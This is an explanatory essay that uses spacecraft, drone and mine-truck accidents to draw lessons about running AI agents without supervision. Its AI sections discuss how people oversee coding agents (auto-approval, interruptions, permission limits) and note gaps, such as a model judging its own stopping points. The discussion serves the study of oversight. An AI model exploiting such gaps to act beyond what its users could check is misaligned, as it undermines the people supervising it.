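# Spacecraft, military drones and driverless mine trucks as precedents for unsupervised AI agents

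## What it means for a machine to act with no one ready to take over

A machine operates unsupervised when no one is watching it, or when the person watching cannot act in time. Deep-space probes have run this way for decades because radio signals take too long to cross the solar system. Military drones run this way when their radio connection fails, and in some large mines haul trucks drive with nobody in the cab. More recently, companies and individuals have begun to leave AI agents unsupervised. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a command line. Accident boards, engineers and mine inspectors have spent decades investigating failures of the older machines. The record for AI agents is short, and most of the incidents in it date from 2025 and 2026. How much people can learn about AI agents from the older machines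 depends on how each machine comes to be unsupervised and what its designers built it to do then.

Most automation relies on a takeover, in which a person assumes control from the machine during operation. When an airliner's autopilot reaches the limit of what it can handle, it disconnects and sounds a warning, and a pilot flies the aircraft. A jammed packing machine halts until a worker clears it. Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, compares this sort of automation to a script. If something happens that the script does not cover, the system "stops and waits for human help".

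Waiting for help works only if help can arrive in time. In *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, Morgan, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives an example from Cassini, the probe that reached Saturn in 2004. If a valve failed to close after the craft had raised the pressure in its fuel tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first bad reading got to Earth, because Cassini's signals took well over an hour to make the trip. A command to fix the problem would take as long again to travel back. Even when a person can intervene in time, Frost suggests that a short spell of autonomy may be worse than none, because that person must first work out what state the spacecraft is in, how it got there and what to do next.

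### How a machine loses its supervisor

For much of a deep-space mission, nobody is monitoring the spacecraft. Morgan calls continuous monitoring desirable but impractical, because time on the large radio antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network and round-the-clock control room staffing are both expensive. JPL therefore designed Cassini to remain in a stable condition for two weeks after a fault without help from the ground.

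In January 2016, the crew of a US Air Force Predator, an armed propeller-driven drone, could watch their aircraft but could not control it. The memory of its flight computer had failed. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), the video still showed a gradual descent while the aircraft did not respond to the pilot's commands. The first warnings had appeared about an hour before it hit the ground.

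Lost link is the loss of the radio connection between an unmanned vehicle and its operators, who usually lose sight and control of the vehicle at the same time. On 4 September 2017 a crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada lost both within a minute of taking the controls of another Predator, which was flying normally at 13,000 feet. Radar controllers and a fighter in the area could not locate it with certainty. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the loss, nobody had found the wreckage when the investigation ended almost a year later.

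A supervisor can also be present and connected but overloaded. STEREO was a pair of nearly identical spacecraft for observing the Sun, and its engineers first planned to have one person monitor the fault-handling software of both during launch. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Cancro and Trela, 2009) explains that the team dropped the idea because different faults could strike both craft at once, and an engineer attending to one might lose track of the other. The team instead assigned one engineer to each spacecraft on each of three shifts. That staffing covered only two machines for a planned 32 hours, and the engineers were specialists who had designed the system.

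These conditions overlap in practice. Cassini went unwatched for long periods, and it was too far away for quick help even when engineers were watching. Someone who starts ten AI agents and goes to lunch has too many to monitor and is also not monitoring any of them.

### How people run each machine

Ground teams control a deep-space probe by sending it sequences of commands to carry out on its own, eight to ten weeks' worth at a time for Cassini. The craft sends back telemetry, or measurements of its own condition. Morgan (2011) reports in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* that a signal took about three hours to reach Cassini and return. Diagnosis takes additional time and can require comparing hundreds of data products with archived records and design documents. JPL engineers therefore leave a fault to the craft only if a response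 from the ground is not feasible or practical, or if something has to happen within a fixed time. People handle all other faults, and even when the craft responds first, people are responsible for finding the cause and returning it to normal work.

A Predator, by contrast, has a pilot, who sits with a sensor operator in a ground control station. They reach the aircraft by line-of-sight radio or, at longer range, by satellite. One crew launches the drone and another takes over for the mission. The Predator that crashed in January 2016 had been flying for about five hours when a crew at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri took control. While the link works, the pilot can respond within seconds.

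Early military drones were mostly remotely piloted, so only part of their accident record concerns autonomy. A Predator crash in February 2016, for example, was a piloting accident. The link from the aircraft to its crew failed, leaving them with unreliable instruments, but the link to the aircraft still worked, and their commands put it into a spin. The U.S. Air Force found that the cause was a failure to follow the checklist for a lost downlink. The accident record is relevant to unsupervised machines mainly where it covers the minutes or hours after a link is lost and the parts of a flight that an onboard program carries out.

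The accident statistics don't separate what a pilot did from what a program did. The US military's most serious accident category, the Class A mishap, covers accidents that cause a death, the loss of an aircraft or damage above a cost threshold. The threshold has risen over time, which can lower the count without making anything safer. A mishap rate is the number of accidents per unit of exposure, usually 100,000 flight hours for aircraft or a million truck hours in mines.

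The mining industry uses the term "autonomous haulage" for driverless trucks directed by a central control system. The University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) reports that 1,070 were operating worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and gives a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. Control room staff watch the fleet and can order a truck to stop. Most of these Australian mines developed under *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum. It asks mine owners to control entry to the area where the trucks work and, where possible, to keep them separate from vehicles with drivers. If a truck fails to stop when the control room orders it to, the mine must report the incident to the state.

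So operators in the control room can act quickly if the mine's wireless network is up, but they cannot always see what they are acting on. One risk listed in the department's code is that someone restarts a vehicle remotely without a proper view of the situation around it.

AI agents have no standard crew. The most detailed account of how people supervise them is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and on customers' use of its models. By default, Claude Code users must approve each action. They can turn this off, and they do so more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approve all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The median stretch of independent work lasts around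 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of the agent's turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That may be right, but an interruption is weak evidence of attention. In 17% of the interruptions, the user stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice just as well after returning to the desk. The data do not separate users at the keyboard, who can stop the agent at once, from users elsewhere, who cannot.

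Customers' own agents are even harder to observe. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a piece of code), Anthropic estimated that 73% involved a person in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic's own model classified each action separately, and the company cannot see what review its customers carry out afterwards.

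### The three basic fallbacks

A fallback is what a machine's designers built it to do when something fails or no one answers. On a spacecraft, fallbacks are part of fault protection, the onboard software and hardware that detect a fault and start the response.

JPL's fault protection uses monitors that compare a measurement, such as a voltage, with a limit that engineers set beforehand. Many monitors also count consecutive bad readings, so that a momentary glitch does not trigger a response. If the count passes its limit, the software starts the response for that fault, which for a wide range of faults ends in safe mode. In safe mode, the software shuts down all non-essential systems, maintains power, points the spacecraft so that it neither overheats nor freezes, puts the hardware in a safe condition, and ends the command sequence in progress. It also sets up a two-way radio link and switches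 to a low-gain antenna, which needs less exact pointing. The spacecraft stays in this condition until engineers on Earth have worked out what happened.

Cassini carried a command-loss timer for the remaining case, in which every monitor reads normal but nobody on Earth can get through. The timer counted down from several days, and each command from Earth reset it. At zero, the software acted as if the craft could no longer receive commands. It first put the craft into safe mode, with the main antenna towards the Sun, and waited 15 hours for the ground team to try again. If no command came, it began swapping radio units for their spares, waiting five to seven hours after each group of changes. After about 5 days and 20 hours, it switched to the backup main computer and started the routine again. Morgan describes this as an endless loop, which only a command from Earth could end.

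Cassini entered safe mode six times between 1998 and 2010. Morgan attributes two of the entries to cosmic rays, two to mistakes in the operators' command sequences, one to a misaligned star sensor and one to an oversensitive setting in the attitude control software. JPL's ground rules do not generally require fault protection to guard against operator error, design error or sabotage. Cassini's fault protection still caught the operators' errors because its general-purpose response does not depend on knowing the cause.

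If the drone loses its link, it flies an emergency mission that the pilot has already entered, with waypoints and altitudes, while the crew works through a checklist to restore the connection. This works only if the onboard computer detects the loss and still has an intact copy of the route. In the February 2016 crash, the emergency mission never started because the aircraft was still receiving commands. In the January 2016 crash it did start, but the memory fault that made the crew lose control had probably also corrupted the stored route, and the aircraft flew towards a false waypoint and altitude until it hit the ground. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its safeguard. JPL's designers try to prevent it by requiring that no single failure can spread from a unit to its spare. They also assume that only one fault happens at a time, which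 keeps the design simple but doesn't account for faults that happen together.

When a haul truck loses communication, its fallback is to stop where it is until workers come to recover it. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum asks more generally for systems that "fail (shutdown) to a safe condition" if any element breaks. Workers can still be at risk when they approach a stopped truck. In 2021, two trucks that had stopped during a network failure drove off as workers were about to board them, according to the state regulator's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (DMIRS, 2021).

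### Machines that can stop and machines that must carry on

A safe state is a condition that a machine can hold without harm until people decide what to do. A parked truck is the clearest example, since it can stand on a mine road for days with little loss except production. The department's code defines the term more loosely and includes a machine that is still operating, if a hazardous event is unlikely when it continues.

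How long a spacecraft can stay in safe mode, its safe state, depends on where it is. During the long cruise to Saturn, the ground team could take two weeks to recover Cassini. In orbit around Saturn, the craft needed three course corrections on every loop, and a two-week pause could have taken it off its path. Safe mode also slowed the connection from the craft to 5 bits per second, so in 2003, before arrival, engineers added a step that switched back to the main antenna after an hour and raised the rate to 1,896 bits per second. Safe mode can also fail outright. NASA lost its Lewis satellite in 1997 while it was in safe mode.

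A drone in the air has no safe state, because its emergency route can keep it flying only until its fuel runs out. Air Combat Command's *Predator accident report released* describes a Predator that lost all its links about eight and a half hours into a mission and never regained them. It flew on without control until it ran out of fuel and crashed, roughly 21 hours after take-off. Near the ground, the time available can shrink to seconds. In August 2023 an MQ-9, a larger drone than the Predator, lost its uplink as it touched down, and its program automatically began a go-around, climbing away for another landing attempt. When the link came back, the crew's controls were in the wrong position. The aircraft stalled four seconds later and hit the runway 21 seconds after it had lifted off. The U.S. Air Force attributed the crash to the loss of the uplink and to the crew's failure to carry out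 the go-around procedure and check the throttle and pitch settings while they were cut off.

During a single mission, a spacecraft can go from being able to stop safely to not being able to, and back. A coasting probe can drop its work and wait, but a probe that has to brake into orbit gets one chance and will fly past the planet if it abandons the maneuver. Morgan describes a rule that, during such critical events, the craft must put completing the event ahead of its own safety, the reverse of the usual order. If a fault interrupts a critical sequence, the software deals with the fault and then resumes the sequence, whereas an ordinary sequence stays cancelled until people restart it. Closing in on another satellite is a similar moment, as NASA found in 2005 when its DART craft ran into the satellite it was supposed to approach.

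### Automated and autonomous

Frost distinguishes "automated" from "autonomous", words often used interchangeably, by who makes the choices. People make an automated system's choices, either by writing them down in advance or by deciding when the system stops and calls for help. An autonomous system makes choices itself and keeps working toward its objective when something unplanned happens. By definition, Frost adds, it cannot stop and wait indefinitely for help. A machine can be partly both, like his example of a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around an unfamiliar room but needs its owner when it gets stuck.

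Mining defines autonomy more broadly. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum considers a machine autonomous if it is meant to do its task "within a set of defined operations without human intervention or direct control". A haul truck meets that definition. Under Frost's definition, though, the truck's response to a dead network is only automation, because it stops and waits. Safe mode, Cassini's long command-loss routine and the Predator's emergency route are also automation, because an engineer or a pilot chose every step beforehand. The precedents are mostly scripts, some of them very good. Spacecraft that choose their own actions are much rarer, and Frost dates the first operational use of such software in space to Deep Space 1, which NASA launched in 1998.

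A script can fail in situations its writers didn't foresee, which is why the department's phrase "defined operations" is important. It refers to the operating envelope, the conditions for which people designed and tested a machine. A mine can set these limits physically, with roads and controlled entrances, and keep its trucks within them.

An AI agent is autonomous by Frost's distinction, because the model chooses its steps as it works instead of following steps written in advance. It also chooses many of the points at which it stops. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The company takes this as some evidence that the model can gauge its own uncertainty, but grants that it may be stopping at the wrong moments. On Cassini, engineers fixed in advance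 the number that determined when to halt. In an agent, the same model does the work and judges when to hand it back, so if it misunderstands the task it can get both wrong, much as the Predator lost both its controls and its emergency route to one memory fault. Limits outside the model, such as restricted permissions or a required approval, do not share that weakness. Anthropic estimated that 80% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one such safeguard.

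## Spacecraft losses in which safe mode failed

A spacecraft that enters safe mode usually comes out of it. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) analyses a database of 240 safe-mode entries on 21 interplanetary craft. Imken, a JPL engineer, and colleagues had compiled it from the records of several space centers, starting with Galileo, launched in 1989. The fitted curves give averages of about 245 days between entries and about 56 hours to recover. Roughly one recovery in twenty belongs to a separate, slower group that took about nine days.

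The figures do not include the number of safe mode entries that ended in the loss of a spacecraft, but it cannot exceed 21, because each of the 21 spacecraft could be lost only once. At least 219 of the 240 entries (91%) therefore left the craft able to continue, and the true number is higher because some of the 21 were still flying in 2019. Cassini was able to continue after all six of its entries.

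The curves also imply that safe mode entries cluster, so the longer a craft has gone without one, the less likely the next is. A mixture of trouble-prone and quiet spacecraft would produce the same pattern, so it may not apply to any single craft. The database leaves out Earth satellites, including Lewis, which NASA lost permanently in 1997. The model also sets aside cascades, in which one entry leads to another, so it doesn't cover how the solar observatory SOHO went out of control in 1998.

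### The loss of Lewis

NASA launched Lewis, a small Earth-observing satellite built by the contractor TRW, on 23 August 1997. Ground controllers lost contact with it three days later, and it re-entered the atmosphere on 28 September. Its program was an experiment in building spacecraft quickly and cheaply, with little government oversight.

TRW's specification for the Lewis spacecraft required a safe mode that would keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours with no help from the ground. According to NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998), TRW relied on that figure when it decided that one crew working one long shift a day would be enough, even in the first month. NASA's managers learned of this arrangement only after the loss. They did know that a radio-frequency conflict with a classified program had lengthened the daily gap in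 ground-station coverage from under three hours to seven.

Lewis was already running on its backup processor at first contact. Nobody could establish why, partly because the onboard recorder failed to play back its launch data. The spacecraft then flew normally for about 45 hours. On the morning of 25 August the crew switched it back to the main processor, and about three hours later they tried to contact it and failed. When the signal returned, Lewis was drifting, with its solar panels about 28 degrees off the Sun and its battery 43% discharged.

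The crew put Lewis into safe mode, watched it for four hours until they were satisfied that it was stable and fully charged, and went off shift. NASA's board gives the rest period as about nine hours in one passage of its report, but says in others that Lewis was untended for 12. The crew did not declare a spacecraft emergency, which would have brought in more people and more antenna time, although the board thought any one of the earlier anomalies justified declaring one.

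The final failure began while ground stations could reach Lewis but nobody was on shift. The returning crew found the spacecraft turning about twice a minute, with its panels almost edge-on to the Sun and its battery 72% discharged. At the next contact, which lasted about five minutes, the battery was 82% discharged. Under time pressure, the crew re-enabled a set of thrusters and commanded three one-second pulses to slow the spin. They had addressed two of the three commands wrongly, so only one pulse fired, and nobody heard from Lewis again.

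### How Lewis began to spin

Any rigid object has three natural axes of rotation at right angles to each other. Each has a different moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change the object's spin about that axis. Spin is stable about the axes with the largest and smallest moments but unstable about the intermediate one. For example, a book held shut with a rubber band tumbles if it is tossed spinning about its intermediate axis.

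If the three moments are A < B < C and the object spins at a rate ω about the middle axis, a small wobble grows exponentially at the rate

λ = ω √[(B − A)(C − B) / (A × C)].

This instability grows at a rate proportional to the spin rate, so an object that isn't spinning doesn't have it, and one that spins very slowly can look steady for hours.

Lewis's safe mode pointed the spacecraft's middle axis at the Sun. To hold it there, the software used thrusters and a single gyroscope, which measured rotation only about the two axes at right angles to the Sun line. The designers thought it unnecessary to measure rotation about the third axis, the line to the Sun. The mistake was easy to make because rotation about that line does not change how much light reaches the panels.

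In orbit, Lewis slowly began to turn about the axis its gyroscope did not measure, probably because the thrusters did not push quite equally. This spin was unstable, and as it built up, some of it moved to the axis with the largest moment of inertia, which the gyroscope did measure. The thrusters fired repeatedly to correct it. To save fuel and keep a fault from spinning up the craft, TRW had programmed the processor to shut the thrusters down if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds about any axis within 61.4 seconds. The processor disabled the main set and handed control to the backup processor, which soon disabled the backup set as well, leaving Lewis with no way to stop the spin.

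An object's angular momentum keeps the same size and direction unless an outside torque acts on it. Lewis had been spinning about the axis that pointed at the Sun, so its angular momentum pointed at the Sun too. The craft then turned by up to 90 degrees, until the axis with the largest moment of inertia lined up with that direction, which left its solar panels nearly edge-on to the light. The battery drained quickly, partly because of how TRW had designed the power and heating systems to work in safe mode.

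TRW had tested the safe mode in a simulation that ran for about twice the required 72 hours, and the craft stayed stable throughout. But the engineers had adapted the simulation from one for an earlier satellite, TOMS, which pointed its stable axis at the Sun and measured rotation about all three axes. The TOMS engineers had studied unequal thrusters with a different tool, so the simulation did not include them, and nobody added them for Lewis. The simulation also started the craft with no spin about the Sun line and placed it in its final 523 km orbit, where there is much less drag than at 300 km, where Lewis really was. By the formula above, a simulated Lewis with no spin and nothing to create one would have stayed steady however long the engineers ran the simulation. A test with real hardware lasted only 100 minutes and left out the same thruster imbalance. When engineers added the imbalance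 to the simulation after the accident, the simulated craft spun up and lost control much as Lewis had.

The flaw could have been discovered at the time. NASA's board found that engineers developing a commercial spacecraft of very similar design at the same time had analysed thruster imbalance, seen the instability and added more gyroscopes to its safe mode. Lewis's control software did not get that kind of independent review, because TRW had moved most of the project to California and left the control team in Virginia.

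### NEAR's 27 hours of silence

On 20 December 1998 the probe NEAR was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes, in the first and largest of the burns needed to match speed with the asteroid Eros. The engine shut down within a fraction of a second. The probe's signal vanished 37 seconds after ignition and did not return for 27 hours.

The shutdown was a false alarm. The engine had started with its usual jolt, and the sideways acceleration exceeded a safety limit that engineers had set too low. Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues point out in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999) that the only earlier firing, in July 1997, had produced a similar jolt, but the team had not recognized its significance. The aborted burn did not by itself endanger NEAR, which could fly past Eros and try again. The trouble came from a command missing from the script stored on board to clean up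 after an abort. The command should have switched control of NEAR's orientation from the thrusters to the reaction wheels, flywheels that turn a spacecraft as they speed up or slow down. The script for the 1997 burn had contained it, and the board could not find out when or why it disappeared.

NEAR had to turn 19 degrees to point its solar panels at the Sun. The thrusters were still controlling its orientation and started the turn, but the script cut their power 24 seconds after the abort. Control then passed by default to the reaction wheels, which could not stop the turn in time, and NEAR swung past the Sun. After 300 seconds off target, an onboard rule moved it from a safe mode that points the panels at the Sun and an antenna towards Earth to a lower one that mainly keeps the panels on the Sun.

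Meanwhile the software had calculated that the craft had too much rotational momentum and prepared a momentum dump, in which thrusters fire to remove it. The thrusters should have taken 30 minutes to warm up but took 37, because an incorrect setting made the software treat a wheel at top speed as if it had stopped. When the first dump ended, the thrusters stayed powered for a few more seconds. Because of the missing command, the control software used them to swing the craft back towards the Sun, which added momentum again and triggered another dump. That dump exceeded its 300-second limit, so a rule switched control to a backup computer. The backup's default settings used the reaction wheels, which undid the effect of the script error about 47 minutes after the abort.

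Hoffman and colleagues could reproduce events up to about this point in 128 simulations, which ran the actual flight code on a ground copy of NEAR's processors. The simulated craft soon settled down unless they added a further fault, but the real one kept dumping momentum. The rules switched between the two control computers five times, reached a built-in limit and stopped intervening. Eight more dumps followed over about seven hours, the longest lasting more than 1,000 seconds, and probably used most of the 29 kg of fuel that NEAR lost. Gyroscope noise could explain the repeated dumps, but only at seven to ten times the level that engineers measured on the real gyroscopes. The investigators also found 17 software errors, some of which could have prolonged the recovery, but even together these did not account for what happened.

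The last dump ended about eight and a half hours after the abort. When the Deep Space Network picked up NEAR's signal the next day, the spacecraft was stable, facing the Sun, with a full battery. The board credits the onboard fault protection with keeping the battery from running out, but adds that it may have made the recovery longer. Nobody on the ground could help during the blackout, so whatever steadied the spacecraft was on board. The board could not establish why it worked in the ninth hour and not in the first.

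Unlike Lewis, NEAR also had enough spare fuel to lose 29 kg and a path that allowed a second attempt. A burn on 3 January 1999 put it on course to reach Eros 13 months late. It had little or no fuel margin left, so another loss of that size would have ended the mission.

A simulated abort would have exposed the missing command beforehand, but the operations team had simulated only a successful burn. The simulator was awkward to use and often produced odd results caused by faults in the simulator itself, which discouraged thorough testing. When engineers simulated the abort afterwards, the script error caused trouble every time. Hoffman and colleagues also thought NEAR's safe modes were too complicated, with control passing too often between computers, and suggested that simple analogue control might be better.

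### SOHO and the commands from the ground

SOHO, a solar observatory and joint project of NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), already had a safe mode of roughly that kind. A hardwired analogue circuit kept it pointed at the Sun using thrusters, Sun sensors and one gyroscope, without the main control computer. SOHO went out of control on 25 June 1998 although nothing was wrong on board. *SOHO Mission Interruption Joint NASA/ESA Investigation Board Final Report* (Trella, Greenfield and colleagues, 1998) attributes the loss to two faulty command sequences and a decision by control room staff.

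SOHO had three gyroscopes for measuring roll, its rotation about the line to the Sun. Safe mode used gyroscope A to steer, gyroscope B triggered safe mode if the craft rolled too fast, and the main computer used gyroscope C. To reduce wear, the operations team changed a command sequence in February 1997 so that it could stop individual gyroscopes when they were not needed. Whenever A was stopped, the ground also had to send a command to switch on a software function that would restart it if safe mode began. The person who wrote the change did not know the system well enough and left that command out. Nobody outside the operations team knew about the change.

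The faulty option went unused for 16 months. Then a conflict over antenna time led the team to fit a gyroscope calibration and a thruster maneuver into one continuous sequence, which they had never done before. On 24 June the new sequence stopped gyroscope A, although nothing that day required it. SOHO's safe mode relied on that gyroscope to steer.

An error in another command sequence left gyroscope B on a setting that multiplied its readings by 20. At 7:16 p.m. US Eastern time, B registered a roll that was not happening, and SOHO entered safe mode. The team found and corrected the setting on B but did not notice that gyroscope A had stopped.

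The operators started the recovery about two hours after the alarm, and the main computer began using gyroscope A to control the craft's roll. A working gyroscope of this type reads slightly off zero when the craft is still, so the computer subtracts a known correction. Gyroscope A had stopped and read exactly zero, so subtracting the correction made SOHO seem to be rolling very slowly. The apparent error grew for about 15 minutes, to roughly 0.15 degrees according to the board's timeline. The thrusters then fired to correct it, which made the craft actually roll. Gyroscope B measured this roll accurately and triggered safe mode again at 10:35.

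Gyroscope A now showed no rotation, while gyroscope B showed some. The team decided that B was faulty and switched it off, which removed the alarm for excessive roll. The thrusters' firing and the changing Sun sensor readings were inconsistent with a craft holding still, but nobody made the connection. No one convened the formal review that NASA's usual procedure required before declaring a key component dead. When the team tried again to return to normal control, the thrusters spun SOHO up with no alarm to stop them. It entered safe mode for the third time at 12:38 a.m. By then it was rolling too fast for the safe-mode circuit, which had no true measurement of the roll, to keep it steady. The signal disappeared about five minutes later.

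SOHO's designers had built safe mode to hold for at least 48 hours to give people time to think. The team began its second recovery attempt 46 minutes after the second alarm. Waiting alone would not have been enough, because safe mode was also unstable without gyroscope A. But Trella and colleagues conclude that checking whether A was spinning, at any time in more than five hours, would have prevented the loss. The team's written procedure called for that check and for a look at three snapshots of data that the craft had saved before each alarm. The team's old control center could not display the snapshots conveniently, a defect reported in 1994 but never fixed. The newer center could, but the team had left it after the first alarm.

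Lewis's ground crew trusted a faulty safe mode and left the craft unattended. SOHO's team was at the controls all evening but repeatedly took the craft out of safe mode before understanding why it was there. They did so partly because they were under pressure to resume observations on a schedule with no slack. Success had also made them overconfident. In March 1998, a similar shortcut after one safe-mode entry had caused another, but SOHO had suffered no lasting damage. By the time the board reported at the end of August, a joint team had made some progress in recovering SOHO, which later resumed operations.

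### What accident boards can establish

Accident boards are best at tracing how a failure happened. For Lewis, engineers could simulate the suspected cause and see the same failure develop. For SOHO, the board had the commands the team sent and the time of each one. Both boards could say with some confidence which step would have interrupted the sequence of events. Accidents of this kind, however, tend to destroy some of the evidence. The NEAR board had similar expertise and spent most of a year on the problem, but the spacecraft's tumbling had caused a low voltage that switched off the data recorder, and the evidence was lost.

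The boards were also not fully independent. APL had built and operated NEAR, an APL engineer chaired the NEAR board, and APL published its report. Richard Freeman, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, sat on all three boards. The boards made similar criticisms, including weak independent review and simulations that left out the case that mattered. The details of each accident support those criticisms well, but the boards' agreement adds less support than it would if they had no member in common.

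Investigation boards are badly placed to judge how often safe mode fails, because they meet only after something has gone wrong and not when safe mode works. Their longer lists of contributing causes are weaker evidence for the same reason. Trella and colleagues name 13 causes for SOHO, including overwork, staff turnover and unclear leadership, but many missions with the same problems may have flown without trouble, and a board has no such group to compare with. A hurried recovery preceded SOHO's loss in June, but the same kind of recovery had done no lasting harm in March.

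A count like the JPL engineers' database includes the uneventful cases, so it is a better guide to how often safe mode fails. But it records a flaw only when a safe mode activates. SOHO's faulty command option sat in the ground system for 16 months before anyone used it, and in any count made during that time, the spacecraft would have looked like one whose safe mode worked.

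## Spacecraft accidents in which stopping was not an option

Lewis, NEAR and SOHO could all have waited for help if their safe modes had held. A spacecraft that is landing, flying or closing in on another satellite has no safe state in which to wait. A lander that shuts off its engine 5 km above the Moon falls for about 80 seconds and hits the ground at around 450 km/h. If it hovers instead, it eventually runs out of fuel and falls. A helicopter in flight also has to land somewhere. A craft approaching a satellite keeps drifting towards it after its thrusters stop, because almost nothing else slows it down over so short a distance.

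A spacecraft that is landing or approaching a target can still have fallbacks, such as an emergency landing or a retreat. But the computer can carry out these maneuvers only if its estimates of height, distance or speed are roughly right. Safe mode needs much less information, mostly the direction of the Sun. One navigation error can therefore ruin both the approach and the fallback.

People on Earth are rarely quick enough to help. A radio signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to arrive, and the final flight of NASA's Ingenuity helicopter there lasted 32 seconds. The Moon is just over a second away by radio, but a descent can fail in less time than a team needs to find out what is wrong. DART, which NASA flew in Earth orbit in 2005, could not receive commands.

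### DART's eleven hours

NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, not the later asteroid probe of the same name) was supposed to find the satellite MUBLCOM and maneuver close to it during a 24-hour mission, without help from the ground. MUBLCOM was a military communications satellite that had been in orbit since 1999 and still worked. Orbital Sciences built both craft. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that the designers left out a command link because they considered this "philosophically consistent" with a demonstration of autonomy.

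The first eight hours after the launch on 15 April 2005 went to plan, although ground staff noticed irregularities in the navigation. Then DART left an orbit about 40 km behind MUBLCOM to begin its approach, and the staff saw it using far more fuel than expected. They could tell that the mission would end early but could not intervene.

Just under 11 hours into the mission, DART collided with MUBLCOM without anyone on the ground knowing. Almost four minutes later, DART's computer calculated that the fuel was nearly gone and began its programmed departure, which went as planned. MUBLCOM ended up in a slightly higher orbit and resumed work after an automatic reset. DART met none of its 14 objectives for close-range flight, which was the main purpose of the $110 million mission.

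The fuel reading was also wrong, because the software overestimated how fast the thrusters were using fuel. About 30% was left. NASA's investigation board calculated that this would have let the spacecraft continue for some more minutes but not complete its mission successfully.

### The loop in DART's navigation software

Navigation software usually keeps a running estimate of a craft's position and speed and corrects it with measurements. At longer range, DART took its measurements from GPS receivers, two on board and one on MUBLCOM. A setting called the gain determined how much weight each measurement had against the running estimate. If a measurement and the estimate differed by more than a fixed limit, the software reset, discarding the estimate and starting again from the main GPS receiver's readings.

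That receiver's velocity reading was consistently wrong by about 0.6 meters per second. After the first reset, the software started from this wrong velocity, so its estimated position drifted away from the measured one until the difference passed the limit and caused another reset. This happened about every three minutes for the rest of the mission. The thrusters used up the fuel correcting errors that existed only in the software.

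A wrong starting speed does not have to cause an endless loop, and simplified arithmetic shows why the gain mattered. Suppose the software starts with the right position and a speed that is wrong by v meters per second. Once a second, it removes a fraction K of the gap between its estimated and measured positions. The gap grows by v each second and shrinks by K times its own size, so it levels off at

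v / K meters.

If v is 0.6 and K is 0.1, the gap stops growing at 6 meters, and the software carries on with a small error. If K is 0.01, the gap grows toward 60 meters. With a reset limit of 50 meters, the software would reset after about three minutes, start again from the same wrong speed and repeat the cycle forever. These values of K and the limit are invented to reproduce the three-minute cycle, and real navigation software corrects its speed estimate as well as its position. But the board found that DART's resets also depended on the gain, which was so low that the calculations could never settle after the first reset. When the board applied the original, higher gain to preflight test data, the resets stopped repeating.

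The specification also required software that could handle velocity errors of up to 2 meters per second, but DART's could not handle an error of less than 1 meter per second. Scott Croomes, the NASA engineer who chaired the board, told reporters that removing any one of the causes would have prevented the failure. "What we found in the investigation is that this almost worked," he said, as Malik reports in *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006).

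### How the errors survived until launch

Developers had changed the reset software to take its new speed from the GPS receiver. Nothing else on board used that reading directly, and most of the team did not know about the change. The people who tested the receiver assumed that the software ignored its velocity output, so they saw no reason to correct the error or add it to the simulator. Because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly, the tests before launch could not reveal the failure. Lewis's tests could not reveal its failure either, because engineers had left the unequal thrusters out of the simulation.

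The team lowered the gain shortly before launch. After most of the testing with flight hardware was over, they had found that one of the simulation models was missing a units conversion. Simulations with the corrected model suggested that a lower gain would improve DART's flying near the target. The team never properly tested the new value on the flight hardware and software, which NASA attributes to schedule pressure. A lower gain gives more weight to the running estimate, which is sensible if the estimate starts from a perfect velocity reading, as it did in the simulator. So the team had probably tuned the software for a better receiver than the one on board.

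The board also found that the designers, who lacked training and experience in this kind of work, had rejected expert advice because they thought following it was risky. Croomes said that the outcome could have been different if they had listened to experts the project was already paying. NASA withheld the board's 70-page report under arms export rules and published a ten-page summary that leaves out what the experts had recommended, so it is hard to say how much the advice would have helped.

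The technical findings are better supported. The board had DART's telemetry, tested hardware and ran many simulations, and it showed that a different gain would have stopped the resets. The board could have been more independent, since Croomes worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, for which Orbital Sciences had built DART. NASA headquarters disagreed with one of the board's organizational findings, which blamed the loose, low-budget type of contract.

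### Why collision avoidance failed with the guidance

The fuel shortage would have ended the mission early in any case, but the collision had an additional cause. To guide its last few hundred meters, DART had a sensor that bounced laser light off targets on MUBLCOM. Between 500 and 200 meters, engineers expected the sensor to measure only the direction to the satellite. Closer in, it could also measure distance, but the software would use those measurements only after DART had passed through a waypoint 200 meters behind MUBLCOM, an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 meters. Because of its navigation errors, DART missed the sphere by less than 2 meters, so the software never used the distance measurements.

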